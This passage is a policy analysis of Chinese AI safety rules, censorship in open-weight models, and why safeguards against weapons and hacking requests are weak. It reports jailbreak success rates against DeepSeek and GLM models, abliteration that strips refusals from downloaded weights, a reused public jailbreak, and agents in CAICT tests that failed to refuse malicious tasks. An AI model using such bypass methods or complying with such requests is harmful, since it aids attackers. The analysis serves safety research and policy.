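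The standard also requires developers to reject any training data source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", and to filter what remains. Chinese developers therefore already need staff and software for removing material before training, a safeguard that still works after someone downloads the model. The rules apply this filtering to the first 29 risks.

### Where weapons and malware appear

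The national standard does not contain the words "weapon" or "malware". Its American translators chose "safety" for the Chinese word *anquan*, which can also mean "security", because the drafters are mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems and less with deliberate abuse.

In the general provisions of its 2024 version, TC260 told providers to watch for long-term risks, including AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and for the use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But the company's assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8, and this passage was in chapter 4, so a developer could ignore it and still report meeting all the requirements. The 2025 standard has no equivalent passage.

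TC260 may have dropped the passage because an assessor can't score "pay close attention". It may also have thought such risks fit better in its voluntary framework, published in 2024. Either reason is compatible with officials taking weapons seriously. But developers still aren't required to prepare any questions on weapons for their filings, which must include thousands on other subjects.

The 31 risks include endangering national security, endangering someone's health, and "other content prohibited by laws". An official could fit weapons or hacking under any of these, so the rules don't clearly permit a Chinese chatbot to help someone build a bomb. Some of the other risks are a poorer fit. One is the *promotion* of terrorism, which a plain recipe for a toxin doesn't do. Developers could also add questions about weapons or hacking to their question banks voluntarily. Those that follow the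 standard closely will probably include some openly malicious requests, which may partly explain why leading Chinese models now refuse them.

However, developers can meet the pass marks without testing jailbreaks. They have to test questions that "obviously" invite illegal content, but they don't have to disguise those questions in code or another language, or spread them over a long conversation. Another clause requires developers to monitor what users type for injection and adversarial attacks, but it doesn't set a minimum detection rate. Training a model to pass these tests would likely produce one that refuses plain requests but gives in to slightly cleverer ones, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did in FAR.AI's tests.

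### A duty on the service

Article 2 of the Chinese central government's Measures exempts companies and research institutions that develop generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. The legal scholars Zou and Zhang likewise describe the Measures as aimed at public-facing services, particularly the safety of their content. So the duty to file comes from running a service, and it is not clear that a developer that only publishes model weights must file.

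According to *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a consultancy's guide for foreign companies, anyone who fine-tunes a released model or hosts it independently for the Chinese public needs a separate filing, while use inside a company generally needs none.

| Who runs the model | What the CAC requires | Who can cut off an abusive user |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, as a public app or API in mainland China | Full filing | The developer |
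| A Chinese app that calls the developer's filed model | Local registration | The app company and the developer |
| Another Chinese company hosting its own copy for the public | Its own full filing | That company |
| A company using its own copy internally | Generally nothing | The company, as an employer |
| A foreign company serving customers abroad | Nothing | That company, if it chooses |
| A private person with enough hardware | Nothing | Nobody |

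The arrangement is fairly coherent inside China, because the public mostly uses AI through companies and the CAC can reach every company. In July 2026, the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reported that officials had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over six million illegal items in the first phase of a CAC campaign. A regulator concerned with what Chinese users read can therefore leave open weights alone. But the system gives much less protection to a hospital in another country whose attacker is running GLM-5.3 on rented servers.

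Although the duty falls on the service, one of the tests has a 90% pass mark that applies to the model's direct output, before any filtering. A developer therefore can't pass by putting a good filter on a badly behaved model, and has to train at least some of the required behaviour into the weights. That training remains if the developer later publishes the same weights. In this way the rules shape open-weight models indirectly, by pushing developers to train content control into them.

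Some Chinese scholars see a gap here too. According to AI Safety in China, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University write that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open models or to track where they spread. They don't think open models urgently need regulation, but they warn that a jump in capability could change this quickly. They propose a permanent centre that would sort models into three tiers. The highest tier is for capable models that would pose a serious threat if used maliciously.

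### What the rules produce

If developers respond to the CAC's rules, their models should be good at censorship. CAISI tested this in November 2025 by asking Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions in four languages and counting how many Communist Party talking points its answers agreed with.

- In Chinese, the model agreed with about 26% of the talking points. DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, scored about the same.
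- In English it agreed with 7%.
- In Spanish and Arabic it agreed with very few.

The 26% is an average share of talking points, not the share of answers that Kimi censored. A model can also censor by refusing to answer or leaving out information.

The standard tells developers to cover every language their service supports, and Kimi K2 Thinking supports English. If Moonshot had trained the model thoroughly to handle political content in both languages, its English score should be closer to its Chinese score. Moonshot may have done most of its safety training in Chinese because Chinese officials and users would be checking, or the model may have picked up official phrasing from Chinese text with little deliberate training. Either way, Moonshot seems to have put less effort into censoring the model's weights than the Chinese score alone would suggest. It might also censor its app more strictly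 with a separate monitor, which would cost less than retraining.

Other developers' models censor more in English. China Media Project, an American research group, asked three models in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1-0528 recommended none and wrote that the government was protecting the culture of all ethnic groups. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some programmes but also praised official ones. GLM-4.5 also denied that Taiwan had a "democratization process". A set of sample questions marketed as a supplement to the standard treats both subjects as threats to national unity. The test covered too few models and questions to show how common such answers are, but it does show that the rules' categories can affect answers in English.

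Censorship may not survive when someone builds a new model from a Chinese one. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, used answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash to train a smaller model, a technique called distillation. CTGT compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. Models from four American companies judged the answers. DeepSeek's model claimed that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model referred to "internment-type facilities".

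CTGT tested only one pair of models and doesn't know why the censorship failed to carry over. It designed the new model for financial reasoning, so the training answers may have contained little about politics. Albergotti concludes that if censorship is so easy to strip away, other guardrails must be too. That is probably true, but this experiment is weak evidence for it, because CTGT didn't test requests that normally trigger safety refusals and built a new model instead of changing the old one.

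### Could firms that censor also block weapons help?

A popular argument is that a company that can stop its chatbot from discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre could also stop it from explaining how to culture a pathogen, and that if it doesn't, it must not care. The strength of this argument depends on how similar the two tasks are.

The standard already requires providers to build a keyword library, a classifier that sorts text by risk and a training set of labelled answers, to check what users type, to employ monitoring staff, and to suspend users who keep entering forbidden content. All of these measures would work on weapons too. If a developer added cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as four new risks, on the same terms as political ones, the standard's minimums imply that it would need 800 more keywords, 200 more test questions and 80 more questions the model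 should refuse. These additions would raise the minimum sizes by 8%, 10% and 16%, which is little extra work for a company that has already filed.

This would provide only modest protection, though. A developer that did all this would have a model that refuses most plain requests about weapons, as several Chinese models already do, but a determined attacker is harder to stop. Suppose a safeguard stops 95% of attempts, the refusal rate the standard sets, and an attacker tries 50 different wordings. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Political censorship can still work at this failure rate, because a user who eventually extracts a paragraph about Tiananmen has learned something that was freely available abroad, and hardly anyone else notices.

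Political subjects are also easier to recognise, because a keyword list can catch their names, dates and places. Cyber requests often can't be sorted this way, and blocking them all would lose a company paying customers, while blocking questions about Tiananmen costs very little revenue. Biological and chemical weapons fall in between, since a list of dangerous pathogens and nerve agents would catch many questions about them, including innocent ones.

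Censorship is in one respect harder than preventing misuse. A model can simply refuse a request for help making a nerve agent, but it often has to give an acceptable answer to a question about China's political system. The developer has to write or label many acceptable answers and train the model to produce them without making it refuse ordinary questions.

So the inference from censorship is fairly strong for biological and chemical weapons and weak for hacking. But CAISI found GLM-5.2's safeguards weaker on biology than on openly malicious cyber requests. If Z.ai had extended its content controls to the most similar harm first, biology should have been easier to fix. Z.ai may have lacked biologists who could write the questions, or it may not have looked for the problem. One model from one company isn't enough evidence to tell which.

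Censorship also doesn't prove that a company is rich, since many of the 1,245 filed services must belong to companies far smaller than Alibaba. A political filter shows only that a developer's total investment (*I*) is above some fairly low floor, so it is weak evidence that the developer could also afford a team to keep finding and fixing jailbreaks.

The comparison also depends on whether the censorship is trained into the model's weights or done by a separate monitor. If a monitor does all of it, weak weapons safeguards in the weights would not be special evidence about the developer's priorities. Censorship in the weights, however, would show that the developer can train lasting behaviour into a model it intends to publish.

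Chinese developers appear to censor both with filters and in the model's weights. Labenz watched monitors replace finished answers in Chinese apps, so some of the censorship is in a filter. China Media Project still got the official line when it reached DeepSeek's model through OpenRouter, an outside service that passes requests to various hosts. This suggests that the censorship was in the weights, though OpenRouter can also pass requests to a developer's own service. The 90% mark for unfiltered output gives developers a reason to put some of the censorship in the weights.

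Censorship in the weights seems patchy. When CAICT and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, tested DeepSeek R1 together, sensitive categories came up in 6% of the model's reasoning (the working it writes before an answer). They called this a new type of content security risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Kimi K2 Thinking's low scores outside Chinese are another sign. Political censorship in the weights may be about as shallow as the refusal of weapons requests, and may look more thorough in apps because a monitor backs it up. Researchers could easily test this by trying the same jailbreaks on political and weapons questions, using one set of downloaded weights, to see which refusals break first. If the political refusals held much longer, that would considerably strengthen the argument that developers chose not to protect against weapons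 misuse.

### Frameworks, benchmarks and drafts

Non-binding Chinese policy documents do cover the risks missing from the standard. TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and version 2.0 in September 2025, and has since produced version 3.0. The framework covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI, which are much the same risks that worry American and British testers.

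SemiAnalysis, the research firm that counted published safety tests, points out that the framework ties no binding duty to a model's capability. The jump in hacking ability from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 therefore didn't change what the framework required of Z.ai, whereas a capability-based rule might have obliged it to test more, add protections or delay releasing the weights. Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute of AI governance at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview summarised by ChinAI that Chinese rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming (attacks on a model by a friendly team looking for weaknesses) and depend mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting to the government in time.

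TC260 could turn parts of the framework into standards, as it did with content. In March 2026 it set up an AI safety working group under Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab, who called at its first meeting for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". In April TC260 published its priorities for the year, which include agent safety, chatbots that imitate people, data protection, and "AI safety guardrails". The guardrails might well cover weapons requests, but none of the six priorities mentions CBRN or cyber misuse. AI Safety in China interprets the list as the group's most immediate drafting work, with fuller plans to come.

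In February 2026, CAICT released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, which adds a category for frontier safety that includes deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains. The results it published in 2025 covered only hallucinations (confident false statements) and the security of coding models. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026 cover only part of the new benchmark, so CAICT may not publish any results on weapons for a while.

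In CAICT's early 2026 tests of agents that run on a user's own device, the agents rarely produced harmful content, but many failed to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. Rules that require testing of what models say, but little testing of what they help people do, would produce this pattern. However, agents are also newer than chatbots and harder to protect in any country, so CAICT would need to run the same tests on foreign agents before anyone could attribute the pattern to Chinese rules.

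A voluntary benchmark could still change behaviour if a bad score embarrassed a company. CAICT mostly publishes its results without naming the models, which makes it easier to persuade companies to take part but removes most of the embarrassment. Customers can't avoid the two coding models it rated high-risk in 2025 because they don't know which ones they are.

A binding law may follow. In July 2026 China's state planning agency reported that it was speeding up work on an AI law, according to Merits & Tree. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have been drafting their own model law, and their latest outline would require developers of foundation models to monitor and assess extreme risks and take technical measures against catastrophe. The government has not said whether it will adopt any of the scholars' proposal.

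The draft cybercrime law covers people who commit offences through computer networks and those who help them, so it could reach hacking that the content rules leave out. Open-weight developers' liability would depend largely on whether courts treated publishing a capable model as help. A developer can't see how people use weights it has published, and could reasonably argue that it didn't know about the offence.

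## How much of the weakness comes from releasing the weights?

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot publish the weights of their best models, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs private. Tests that compare the two groups therefore often compare a model on its own with a model protected by its provider's other safeguards. Part of the gap would remain even if Chinese companies trained their models to refuse as well as American models do.

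### Why companies give their models away

Many foreign customers won't send their data to a Chinese company's servers. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, who said that the company had to be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API". A foreign bank that downloads GLM-5.3 can run it without Z.ai seeing how it is used, and so can a criminal. Releasing weights attracts these customers because the company can't see what they do, which also means it can't use account monitoring to catch misuse of the downloaded copies.

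Release also brings publicity. Z.ai kept its flagship closed in 2024 and changed course after DeepSeek's R1, when its leaders saw that a company could become famous by giving a model away and still earn something from its API. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a less commercial reason in a 2024 interview that Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) cite in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* He called open source a cultural behaviour that earns respect. The attention helps start-ups find investors and staff too, as Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*

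The strategy has worked, at least in getting the models widely used. Chinese open models' share of traffic on OpenRouter rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later, according to Kotasthane and colleagues. Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Alibaba's Qwen. Rakuten AI 3.0, which the Japanese government partly funded, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

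Free models can also lead to paid business. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, says they create demand for computing power, which Alibaba's cloud division rents out. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, gave the example of a start-up that trains Kimi K2 further to make a specialised legal agent. Such customers need to alter the model, and the same access lets other people train away its refusals. If a developer could lock its weights against retraining, doing so would defeat part of its purpose in releasing them.

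Yang had been more sceptical of open release in March 2024, before Moonshot published any Kimi weights. He said that a company with the leading model would probably be irrational to give it away, but that companies that were behind might. If he was right, open release is partly a result of being behind, so the economic and open-release explanations overlap.

Observers disagree about whether a shortage of chips also pushes companies to release their models' weights. Webster, who researches Chinese technology policy at Stanford, writes that start-ups struggle to serve users while training their next model, and releasing a model lets others serve users for them. Kotasthane and colleagues reject this explanation because Alibaba has the most computing power in China and has released the most models. But ByteDance is also rich and keeps its main chatbot model closed, and Alibaba has held back several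 of its best models. Chip shortages probably matter for the start-ups and explain little about Alibaba.

The state also encourages release. President Xi Jinping endorsed "open source and openness" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The slogan dates from 2017 and also covers things like datasets and research, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, so Xi did not promise that every leading model would stay free. Open weights are useful to officials because government, military and financial bodies can run the models offline on classified data, and Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to them.

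*Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, treats open release as part of China's industrial strategy. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as more commercial than political, and Chinese lab leaders told Graylin that they had felt no government pressure to close their models. Companies might well say this to an American visitor even if it were untrue, but their behaviour fits it. Z.ai copied a rival's success, and Alibaba has gone back and forth on open release. If the choice has mostly been theirs, they could also have released later or with more protection.

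### Companies that keep some models closed

ByteDance publishes some models but keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba sold the strongest versions of Qwen 3.6 and 3.7 only through its own service, returned to open release with Qwen 3.8, and then withheld the weights of a later flagship in November. Chinese media described an argument inside Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who wanted API revenue. Moonshot's staff told The Strategist's contributor that the company's researchers also favoured release, while its marketing team preferred the income from closed models.

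MiniMax published the weights of its video model, MiniMax-H3, in August 2026 under a licence that bars anyone in the United States, the European Union, Britain or South Korea from using them. AI Under Heaven's *MiniMax Just Locked Out the West* reports that the company cited uncertain regulation of deepfakes, content and copyright, and that its head of developer relations pointed to lawsuits from Hollywood studios. So a Chinese developer can restrict a release when it sees a risk to itself. MiniMax's main restrictions concern location, large companies' revenue and the use of its outputs to train rival models.

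Until the autumn of 2026, the reasons Chinese companies gave for holding back weights mostly concerned money and legal risk, and rarely cyberattacks or weapons.

ByteDance would make a good test of whether releasing the weights explains weak safeguards. It is rich, it answers to the same regulator as DeepSeek, and it keeps its flagship models' weights private. If release were the main cause, ByteDance's Doubao should resist cyber and biology jailbreaks about as well as a closed American service. But CAISI, FAR.AI, SaferAI and Irregular have focused on models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot.

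### What a download removes

Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of release. Suppose users send a model 1,000 harmful requests, refusal training stops 90% of them, and a filter on the developer's service stops 90% of the rest.

| Copy of the model | Stopped by refusals | Stopped by the filter | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the developer's service | 900 | 90 | 10 (1%) |
| Downloaded and unaltered | 900 | None | 100 (10%) |
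| Downloaded, with refusals trained away | Almost none | None | Nearly 1,000 |

The 1% may be optimistic, because a request clever enough to get past the model is more likely than average to get past the filter too. If the filter stopped only half of what the model let through, 50 requests would succeed on the service, and only twice as many would succeed on the downloaded model.

Now suppose another developer trains its model less thoroughly, so that refusals stop only 20% of the same requests and the downloaded model lets 800 through. A tester who compares this download with the first developer's service finds 800 successes against 10, an 80-fold gap. Release accounts for a factor of 10 (from 10 to 100) and weaker training for a factor of 8 (from 100 to 800), but the tester sees only the combined gap.

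CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 has this problem, since only the American models had their filters on. CAISI could separate the two effects, because its capability tests used versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards switched off. If it sent its biology questions to those versions, the change in their answers would show how much of the American lead comes from filters, which no open-weight developer can attach to a download.

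The last row of the table describes something that happens routinely. One common method is abliteration, which finds the internal pattern associated with refusing and removes it from the weights. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel) reports that Hugging Face offers thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" models, so an attacker can usually download a model that someone else has already modified. Refusals can also weaken by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which ordinary users damaged a model's safety training while adapting it for harmless purposes, and standard tests often missed the damage.

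Once somebody has stripped the refusals, a carefully trained model is no safer than a carelessly trained one. This gives open-weight developers a partly valid excuse to neglect jailbreaks. The excuse doesn't apply to people who use the original version, including customers of companies that host it unaltered. In the example, better training still cuts these users' successes from 800 to 100.

### Safeguards that could survive a download

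The main candidate is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. In the best-known experiment, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents likely to teach knowledge relevant to biological weapons, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. A list of terms flagged suspicious documents, which a classifier then judged.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, as an attacker might. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after training. Filtering did not measurably reduce the models' unrelated abilities, and it added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

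That price is low enough that money can hardly be the main obstacle for Alibaba, or even for Z.ai. The filter has larger drawbacks. Specialists have to decide which parts of virology are dangerous, and the model loses some legitimate biology knowledge. A developer also can't apply the filter to a model it has already trained, so it has to wait for the next full training run. Chinese developers would not be starting from nothing, though, since the national standard already requires them to remove illegal content from training data.

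The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. They were also far smaller than the largest Chinese models, such as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (The Wire China, 2026), about 400 times as many. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the general science left in its training data.

CAISI's biology test can't show whether a Chinese developer has tried this, because it didn't check accuracy. A model trained without the relevant virology might readily give wrong answers, and CAISI would count that as a failure. Having a biologist check a sample of the answers would answer the question, though CAISI might prefer not to publish the results.

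Filtering looks much less promising against cyberattacks. Fixing a memory error and exploiting it both require understanding it. The code, manuals and bug reports that make a model good at programming are full of information about how software breaks, and programming ability is the main thing Z.ai sells. Removing exploit code would take away some examples but not the underlying skill.

Hacking tasks also supply much of the information a model needs. In ExploitBench, the model receives the flawed program and the patch that fixes it. It still needs to be able to work through a long problem, and a data filter doesn't remove that ability. Kevin Xu, an investor who writes about Chinese technology, argues in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that the newest models stand out because they can carry a project through 10, 20 or 50 steps, and that the same ability lets them find and repair flaws.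 Developers can reduce a model's offensive abilities before release, as Tencent and Moonshot did with recent models, but this may also make it less useful for security work.

Developers could also try unlearning, or tamper-resistant designs that make retraining harder. Petropoulos and colleagues report that critics say these methods either weaken useful abilities or fail against a determined attacker, but they think it is too early to dismiss them. For now, an open-weight developer has one fairly good lasting safeguard for biology and none of similar strength for cyber, so on cyber, at least, some of the weakness comes from the decision to release the weights.

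### An American model with open weights

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, which allows a comparison of American and Chinese models that lack the same outer protections. CAISI's 2025 evaluation included gpt-oss, but the announcement gives only a combined jailbreak figure for the American models, 8%, compared with 94% for DeepSeek.

The combined figure still limits how badly gpt-oss can have done. If all four American models took the jailbreak test and counted equally, their rates add up to 32%, so gpt-oss answered at most 32% of the requests, and only if the other three answered none. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) puts the American results between 5% and 12%. If that range covers individual models, gpt-oss answered at most 12%. Both limits assume that CAISI included gpt-oss in the jailbreak test as well as in the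 wider evaluation.

gpt-oss was roughly as good at hacking as its Chinese rivals, so it wasn't a weak model that might be easy to protect or not worth attacking. NIST reported that it solved 49.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, while DeepSeek V3.1 solved 40%. DeepSeek's model was better at software engineering.

So publishing weights probably doesn't force a developer to accept a model that is vulnerable to common jailbreaks. OpenAI seems to have trained gpt-oss to resist them even though it knew people would alter the weights. Hundreds of abliterated versions, with the refusals removed, have since appeared. The original model's refusals help only against people who try to jailbreak an unaltered copy, not those who download an abliterated one.

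OpenAI also tested for the special danger of open weights before releasing gpt-oss. It delayed the release for further safety tests and deliberately retrained the model to do harm, to see what an attacker could make it do. It released gpt-oss after concluding that it was no more dangerous than models already available. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests, though they may have run such tests privately.

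The comparison rests on one American model, from a company with some of the best safeguards in the industry and far more money than DeepSeek. It is good evidence that release alone doesn't explain DeepSeek's 94%, but it can't show whether budget or priorities explain the rest. Google, Meta and Nvidia also publish weights. If CAISI tried its jailbreaks on their models and most complied, DeepSeek would look fairly normal for an open-weight developer and OpenAI would look like the exception.

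### What happens on the developers' own services

If releasing the weights were the whole problem, Chinese models should be well protected wherever the developer still controls them. DeepSeek has claimed something like this. In its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025 after peer review, DeepSeek rates the model's own safety as moderate, comparable to the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and as superior with the company's risk-control system added. That system checks conversations separately from the model and doesn't come with the weights.

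DeepSeek ran this evaluation itself, and it covers more kinds of harm than cyberattacks and weapons. Still, the result is what the open-release explanation predicts, and it means DeepSeek knew in 2025 how much protection is lost when someone downloads the model.

Outside testers have found much less protection on DeepSeek's service. When Struppek and colleagues attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro through the company's API, attackers with little skill got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and other terrorism. One public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged.

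A company that runs a service could probably have blocked that jailbreak with a new filter rule, without changing the weights. DeepSeek's risk-control system may protect its app but not its API, or it may run on both and look mainly for other content, such as politics. Neither explanation has much to do with releasing the weights. SaferAI got a similar result from Z.ai's API, where GLM-5.2 refused nothing.

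Developers could reply that an attacker can always take the same model to another host. This reply is weaker if the model is hard to run without the developer, and Chinese developers themselves often say that it is.

### Who can run a model with trillions of parameters?

A senior engineer at Zhipu (Z.ai) told Cheung and Wang in July 2026 that publishing the weights of China's most advanced models changes little. He argued that most people lack the computing power to use them at a scale that would threaten China's security, and that the United States, the one country that has it, already has stronger models. Webster agrees that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. On this view, the realistic users of the weights are businesses, which can be identified and have something to lose if they misuse them.

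The argument holds for individuals at home, but attackers can rent hardware. At one byte per parameter, the precision CAISI used to run GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 would take up 2,800 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill about 20 chips. Three standard eight-chip servers would hold them and leave some memory for the conversation. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, the servers would cost $72 an hour, or about $1,700 a day. They would be too slow for a popular chatbot, but a ransomware gang running one agent on one company's network would need far less than their full capacity.

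The engineer was also talking about threats to Chinese national security, which is a high bar. An attack that shuts down a regional hospital doesn't meet it, and neither would most of the incidents in 14 countries that CrowdStrike linked to a DeepSeek model. Ding and Anderson report that hackers like open-weight models because they can run them locally and configure them as they please. Webster, who is more cautious than the engineer, points out that an attacker also needs skill, computing power and a motive to attack China. He leaves open whether any group has all three and lacks only a stronger open model.

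The two Chinese arguments are also in tension. If hardly anyone can run the weights, most misuse has to go through a service, so filters and account monitoring on DeepSeek's or Z.ai's API are worth having. If attackers can easily go elsewhere, the weights are dangerous in the hands of people who aren't businesses. A company can't defend releasing the weights by citing the cost of hardware and also defend an unfiltered API by saying attackers can easily switch, at least for the same model.

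Other hosts are a gap because each decides for itself what to filter, but developers have some influence over them. Moonshot and Alibaba now seek a share of the revenue from outside companies that serve their largest models. A revenue-sharing contract could also require the host to filter weapons requests and close abusive accounts. Such terms would work only on hosts that sign and obey them. Özcan and colleagues note that Chinese researchers allegedly used Meta's open models for military purposes although the licence prohibited it. But well-known hosts probably carry a large share of the traffic, and they have reasons to comply.

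### Can a release be withdrawn?

Some of the people Nathan Labenz met in China were comfortable with open weights because they believed the state could have a dangerous model delisted. This is partly true inside China. A company that kept offering a delisted model to the public would be breaking the rules on services, and people who tried to use it against the state would struggle to hide. Webster describes several layers of identity checks and surveillance between a Chinese internet user and a large audience, and thinks officials are probably right to feel in control of their domestic internet.

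Even there, withdrawing a model would not remove every copy. Companies can generally use their own copies internally without a filing, and downloaded copies remain after a website removes the original. The state's advantage is that it can find and punish people who use the copies openly.

Beijing has almost no such power abroad. Withdrawing a published model would have no practical effect because copies would remain online, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* People elsewhere may also have altered the model and passed it on under another name. Foreign governments can't easily control these models either. Cheung and Wang write that Washington has no legal tool for controlling published weights, and that the one rule that came close, issued by the Biden administration in January 2025, exempted models that anyone could already download. The government rescinded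 it before it took effect.

Recalling an open model also does not stop attackers abroad from using it against China. Suppose a future open model were very good at breaking into hospital networks, and Beijing had it removed from every Chinese cloud within a day. A gang in another country could still use its copy against hospitals in Shanghai, while Chinese security teams would have lost easy access to it for defence. Delisting makes most sense if officials mainly fear what people inside China might do with a model.

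## How much safety work do the developers do?

DeepSeek could probably have blocked the old jailbreak on its API with a little staff time. Outsiders can't see how many people a Chinese developer has working on problems like this, so they usually start with what the company publishes.

### 31 results for 857 models

The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety tests of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. According to The Indian Express, 31 of the models, or 3.6%, had a published result that the researchers could match to that specific model. Only nine models had one by launch.

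The researchers read model cards (short documents that describe a model and its tests), launch notes and technical reports. According to the Arabic news site Arab48, they accepted a number or a substantive conclusion about harmful answers, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. They did not count a company's general statement that it had trained a model to be safe. They found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models. The remaining 13 must have had some disclosure but no matching result, perhaps because a company had reported on a whole family of models at once.

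The 3.6% figure makes the companies look worse than they probably are, because a result for a main model didn't count for its other sizes and versions. A company that released a model in ten sizes and thoroughly tested only the largest would score 10%, while one that briefly tested its single model would score 100%. SemiAnalysis itself warns against ranking the companies by their percentages. The period also begins almost two years before ChatGPT, when such tests were rare everywhere.

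SemiAnalysis gave no figure for American companies, so we can't tell from its review whether 3.6% is unusual. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models, but American companies also release minor versions. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index offers a partial comparison. According to Blockport's *US-China AI Gap Narrows; Safety Benchmarks Lag*, it found that most leading developers don't publish comparable results for safety, fairness, security or factual accuracy. Only one model, Claude Opus 4.5, had results on more than two of the benchmarks that Stanford tracked. Stanford's standard is stricter than SemiAnalysis's in some ways, because it counts only shared benchmarks and not, for example, a company's own biology test. Under SemiAnalysis's rules, the American figure is probably well above 3.6% and well below 100%.

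The firm also found that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This finding matters more for misuse, and it doesn't depend on how anyone counts small versions.

### Tests that nobody publishes

The companies certainly run tests that they don't publish, since they submit self-assessments to the CAC and don't have to show them to anyone else. SemiAnalysis wouldn't count those results, or the CAICT results, which ChinAI notes are mostly anonymous.

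The 3.6% figure is a very poor estimate of the share of Chinese models that have had any safety testing, because developers almost certainly run private content tests. They may also test privately for dangerous capabilities, but the Cyberspace Administration of China's list of 31 risks doesn't name weapons or malware. DeepSeek says in a public document about its training that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but it gives no results that a reader could match to a model.

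A company with a good result on a safety test has a reason to publish it, because foreign customers worry about Chinese models and publishing takes almost no effort once the test is finished. If a company publishes no result, that is therefore some evidence that it didn't run the test or didn't like the result. It is weaker evidence for companies that regard safety assessment as a matter between themselves and the government.

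DeepSeek has published at least one bad safety result for its own model. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* points to a figure in DeepSeek's technical papers showing that jailbreaks worked on its model up to three times as often as on equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek said that its risk-control system had fixed this. Researchers at the China Media Project, which publishes Lingua Sinica, tried DeepSeek's website and report that a simple jailbreak still got instructions for making explosives, anthrax and fentanyl from DeepSeek's R1. They got similar instructions from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The researchers specialise in media rather than chemistry, so their judgement that the instructions were accurate needs some caution.

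DeepSeek had published this result by September 2025, months before DeepSeek-V4-Pro did badly in FAR.AI's tests, so the company must have known about the problem.

Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that runs the public risk monitor, reviewed ten major Chinese companies for the July 2026 edition of its report on AI safety in China. It found that five had recently published a safety evaluation with a model release. On Cognitive Revolution, Nathan Labenz adds that these five don't necessarily do so for every release.

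The two figures, half of the companies and 3.6% of the releases, can both be right. If ten companies each released 80 models, and five of them published results for six models apiece, half the companies would have published something, but only 30 of the 800 releases, or 3.75%, would have results.

The five companies that publish safety evaluations only sometimes probably could have paid for the ones they skipped. Most of the cost of an evaluation is in designing the questions and the scoring, so running it again on the next model is much cheaper. These companies may have put release dates first, or perhaps nobody inside or outside them asked for another evaluation. But delaying a release can also hurt a company, and for a start-up that depends on attention from each new model, the delay could hurt more than the expense of the evaluation.

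### Who works on safety, and on which harms?

A count of safety staff would be a closer measure of total investment (*I*), but it would help explain weak misuse safeguards only if it separated the people who review political and illegal content from those who test whether a model can help with an attack. It is rarely easy to tell these groups apart from company announcements.

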